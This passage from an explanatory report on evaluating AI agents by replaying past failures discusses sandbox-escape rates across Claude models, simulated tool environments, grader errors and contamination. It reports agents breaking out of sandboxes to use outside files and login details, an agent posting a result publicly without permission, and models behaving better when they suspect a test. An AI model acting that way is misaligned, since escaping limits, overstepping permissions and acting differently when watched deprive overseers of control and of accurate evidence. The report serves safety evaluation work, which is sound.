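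Anthropic also uses synthetic variants. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions new alignment tests with "scenarios modeled on real incidents" and acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from a larger test, which compared models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the agent. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the agent could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or login details from outside the sandbox.

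| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, while the gap between the last two models is only about four scenarios. Help Net Security presents this as a test for sandbox escapes, not as a replay of particular incidents. The rates also provide little evidence about ordinary work, where few tasks require the agent to break a rule.

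Anthropic's overall risk estimate has changed less than these rates. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept that rating, despite the much lower rate of sandbox escapes.

Three outside evaluators also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release: the AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR worked with an early version, which was stronger at AI research than the released one. Anyone who relies on an outside test should check that the evaluator ran the version users will get.

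### Outside systems that the tester can't restore

If a failure involved a live website or a company's database, the tester needs to replay it on a substitute, because an untested model acting on the real system could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues measured how much an imperfect environment can distort a result. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from the period when it was in use, then compared its failure rate with the rate they had observed during that period. The model and the conversations were the same, so any consistent difference came from the environment.

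The difference was modest for most categories, but the largest errors came mainly from this source. The forecast for the calculator failure was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate responses and the production version, and they have since corrected the mismatch.

For agents, they had a second language model imitate the tools. They worked with about 120,000 runs by coding agents inside OpenAI, and gave the imitator four aids:

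- the original run, so that an identical tool call gets an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

A separate model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all four aids, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. The imitator can also use the original run to reproduce temporary tool failures. These matter in a replay because, as Williams and colleagues note, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

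An improved agent may well take a different route from the old one, and the imitation then becomes less reliable because the original run has fewer matching tool calls.

### A history written by another model

In a continuation, the new agent inherits the old agent's decisions. In the disk-space example, the old agent may have spent several steps preparing to delete the shared folder. A new agent that then deletes the folder has failed, but it might never have started preparing to do so on its own. Conversely, the new agent may notice an odd plan in the history and become more careful than usual.

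To measure this effect, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the same environment on conversations with GPT-5.2 and on conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. They calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in their forecasts would have been a factor of about 2.5. This error includes the effects of changes in what users asked and in how the earlier model had answered.

The figure comes from chat, where the new model wrote only one response. The effect could be larger in an agent's run with hundreds of tool calls. A tester can check for this effect by continuing the same case from several points, say 5, 20 and 35 steps before the failure. If the new agent fails only from the latest point, the inherited history is probably part of the cause.

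### Graders that make mistakes

A simulator can detect a collision, but deciding whether an agent exceeded its instructions takes judgment. Developers usually use another language model to make that decision, and it can flag acceptable behavior or miss a violation.

False alarms are most harmful in random samples. If 10 responses in 100,000 are real failures and the grader wrongly flags one good response in 10,000, about half of its flags will be false. In a replay of 100 past incidents, the same grader would rarely raise a false alarm. Missed failures are the greater danger there, because a single miss can make a failed replay look clean. People can read every transcript in a set that small.

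A grader may also need to see the model's reasoning to recognise deception, and outside evaluators usually can't see it. Williams and colleagues tested this on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts of misaligned behaviour were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader saw the reasoning and 3.1 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

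Outsiders can also run this kind of test with WildChat. OpenAI ran five models on about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and warns that old public conversations may not bring out the same failures as current private ones. Over all categories, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

### Incidents that become public

When a developer publishes a detailed account of an incident, later models may train on it. A new model could then pass the replay because it trained on the account, even if it would still fail in a similar case.

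Traces of an incident can also reach other agents directly. After OpenAI's long-running model posted a result publicly without permission, an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 found the post, used the result and credited it.

The closest measurement comes from a test of ability in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reran 11 problems after removing leaked answers, and the model still got 8 right. It may have relied on the leaks for the other three, though some answers might have changed on a second run anyway.

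For a published incident, a tester can check for this by also running variants with the same temptation but different names, tools and setting.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when a scenario looks like a test than it would in real use. OpenAI states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The risk depends on how the failure is replayed, because synthetic tasks tend to look artificial.

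Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's own runs to the model and asked it whether each came from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests as tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions.

This affects how to read the sandbox results, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose a model breaks out in 6% of the scenarios it takes for real work and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the test scenarios, the measured rate is 3%, compared with 6% in real use.

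A tester can compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, but the model may suspect a test without writing that down. Starting from real conversations helps more because it gives the model less reason to suspect a test, as long as the restored environment contains no clues, such as a clock that doesn't match the dates on the files.

### What carries over from control tasks

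The same statistical methods apply directly here, including repeated runs, control runs on the old model and held-out failures. OpenAI's results on hateful content also agree with the finding from the control tasks that a set of past failures can't be used to estimate failure rates.

We know less about how often a new model repeats its predecessor's failures. Xu and colleagues found that between 40% and 62% of the failures in the logs they studied recurred, but they compared versions of one network from a single training run. Two releases of a language model can also differ in their training data, tools and safeguards. OpenAI did not publish the counts from its replay, which could have provided a comparable figure.

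Searching for new failures near old ones is also harder with language-model agents. Indago can turn a parked car by a tenth of a circle and calculate whether the risk goes up. An instruction such as "leave shared folders alone" can't be changed by a measured amount, and a small change in wording may alter the task completely. The studies of parking, walking and driving did not test whether a failure predictor trained on agents' transcripts could guide the search well enough to reduce the number of runs.
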